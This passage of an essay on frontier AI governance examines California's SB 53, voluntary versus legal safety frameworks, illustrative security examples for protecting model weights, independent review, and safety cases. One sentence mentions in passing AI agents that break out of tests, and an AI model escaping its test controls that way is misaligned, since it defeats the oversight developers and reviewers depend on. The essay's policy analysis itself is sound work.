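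Anthropic keeps separate documents for legal and voluntary purposes, which is at least consistent with this incentive. Gallagher calls its Frontier Compliance Framework significantly thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached. When Anthropic published the framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not abandon their safety practices "quietly". Two months later it dropped the pause commitment, but SB 53 did not apply to that decision because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

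Developers cannot reduce their frameworks to nothing, because SB 53 lists the subjects that each one must cover. The act also requires developers to justify material changes, which is a weak form of "comply or explain" for the framework as a whole. A developer may drop a promise if it explains why, but it can explain after the change, and the act does not require the reason to be good.

### Making examples harder to misuse

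Drafters could repair some of these weaknesses while keeping the examples. They could start by stating an objective, such as keeping out criminal groups. "Reasonable care to prevent theft" covers everyone from an amateur to a foreign intelligence service, and stopping the latter costs more. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 per cent chance. If Alder promised to keep out criminal groups and one got in, it would have to explain a specific failure. If a state got in, Alder might still have kept its promise, and the public would at least know that it had never claimed to be safe from states.

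Lists of examples also go out of date. Adding a date to a list is easy, and a reader who sees that it is from 2024 will not expect it to cover AI agents that break out of tests. SB 53 already requires developers to review their frameworks every year, and they could use that review to delete old examples as well as add new ones.

Readers don't always take account of counterexamples. The accountants who read both an example and a counterexample responded as if they had seen only the example. Alder's pledge could have included a counterexample warning that monitored systems are not enough if nobody checks the software that suppliers install on them, but staff might have overlooked it. Putting the warning inside the example, next to the measure it qualifies, may work better than adding a separate case at the end of the list, though nobody appears to have tested this on security staff. Either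 approach would also require Alder to foresee the problem with suppliers, which is easier after the theft.

The voluntary drafts do worst in the table's column on who decides, which outside review would change. Williams and Freund explain that under Anthropic's current policy, an independent party reviews a risk report only if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has made significant redactions. The yearly outside check still covers only procedures. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist for broader reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them.

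Review does little good if the standard is empty, as Gallagher argues of Anthropic's compliance framework, which she expects any auditor to pass. Her model is financial auditing, where a private body of experts supervised by a federal regulator, rather than the companies themselves, writes American accounting standards. The reviewer of a pledge with examples would at least need permission to judge whether the measures were adequate.

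### Safety cases

A safety case would give that reviewer a structured argument to judge. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that industries such as nuclear power and aviation already rely on safety cases. They became popular after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules made companies think about safety as a whole.

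A safety case has four parts. Buhl and colleagues write about the safety of entire AI systems, but the same structure suits Birch's weights:

- The objective is what Birch has to show, such as that a criminal group with a budget of €1 million could not obtain usable weights.
- The argument is that stolen files are useless without the sealed chips, that the chips never release readable weights, and that no employee can change this alone.
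- The evidence might be the results of attacks on the chips by independent specialists.
- The scope limits the claim to Birch's current chips and data centres, so a new supplier would require a new argument.

The system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, as customs law puts the burden of proof on importers. This approach also suits illustrative measures. Buhl and colleagues think that safety cases would let companies' frameworks rely more on outcomes where nobody can yet specify the right safeguards. Birch would not have to justify skipping the four measures, but Alder could not simply report that it had taken them. It would have to argue that they were enough, and a good reviewer would have questioned the assumption, which Alder would need to make, that its suppliers' software was trustworthy.

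Not every reviewer is good. Critics also argue that safety cases can give false assurance, because a convincing case is very hard to write and to check. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. One objective in their illustrative sketch is to keep the chance that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Nobody can test such a figure directly. An objective about thieves with a fixed budget is more modest, and specialists can at least test it by trying to steal the weights.

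With these repairs, the second draft might read: "We will take reasonable care to prevent criminal groups from stealing our model weights. The four measures below are examples, last reviewed in January 2027. Every year we will write a safety case for this aim, and an independent reviewer will publish whether it accepts the case." Birch would keep the first promise if the reviewer found its argument sound, so Birch would no longer be the only judge. People could still dispute after the theft whether Alder had taken reasonable care, but they could compare the thieves' route with the assumptions in Alder's safety case. Few people would say Alder had taken reasonable care if the reviewer had questioned the supplier and Alder had done nothing.
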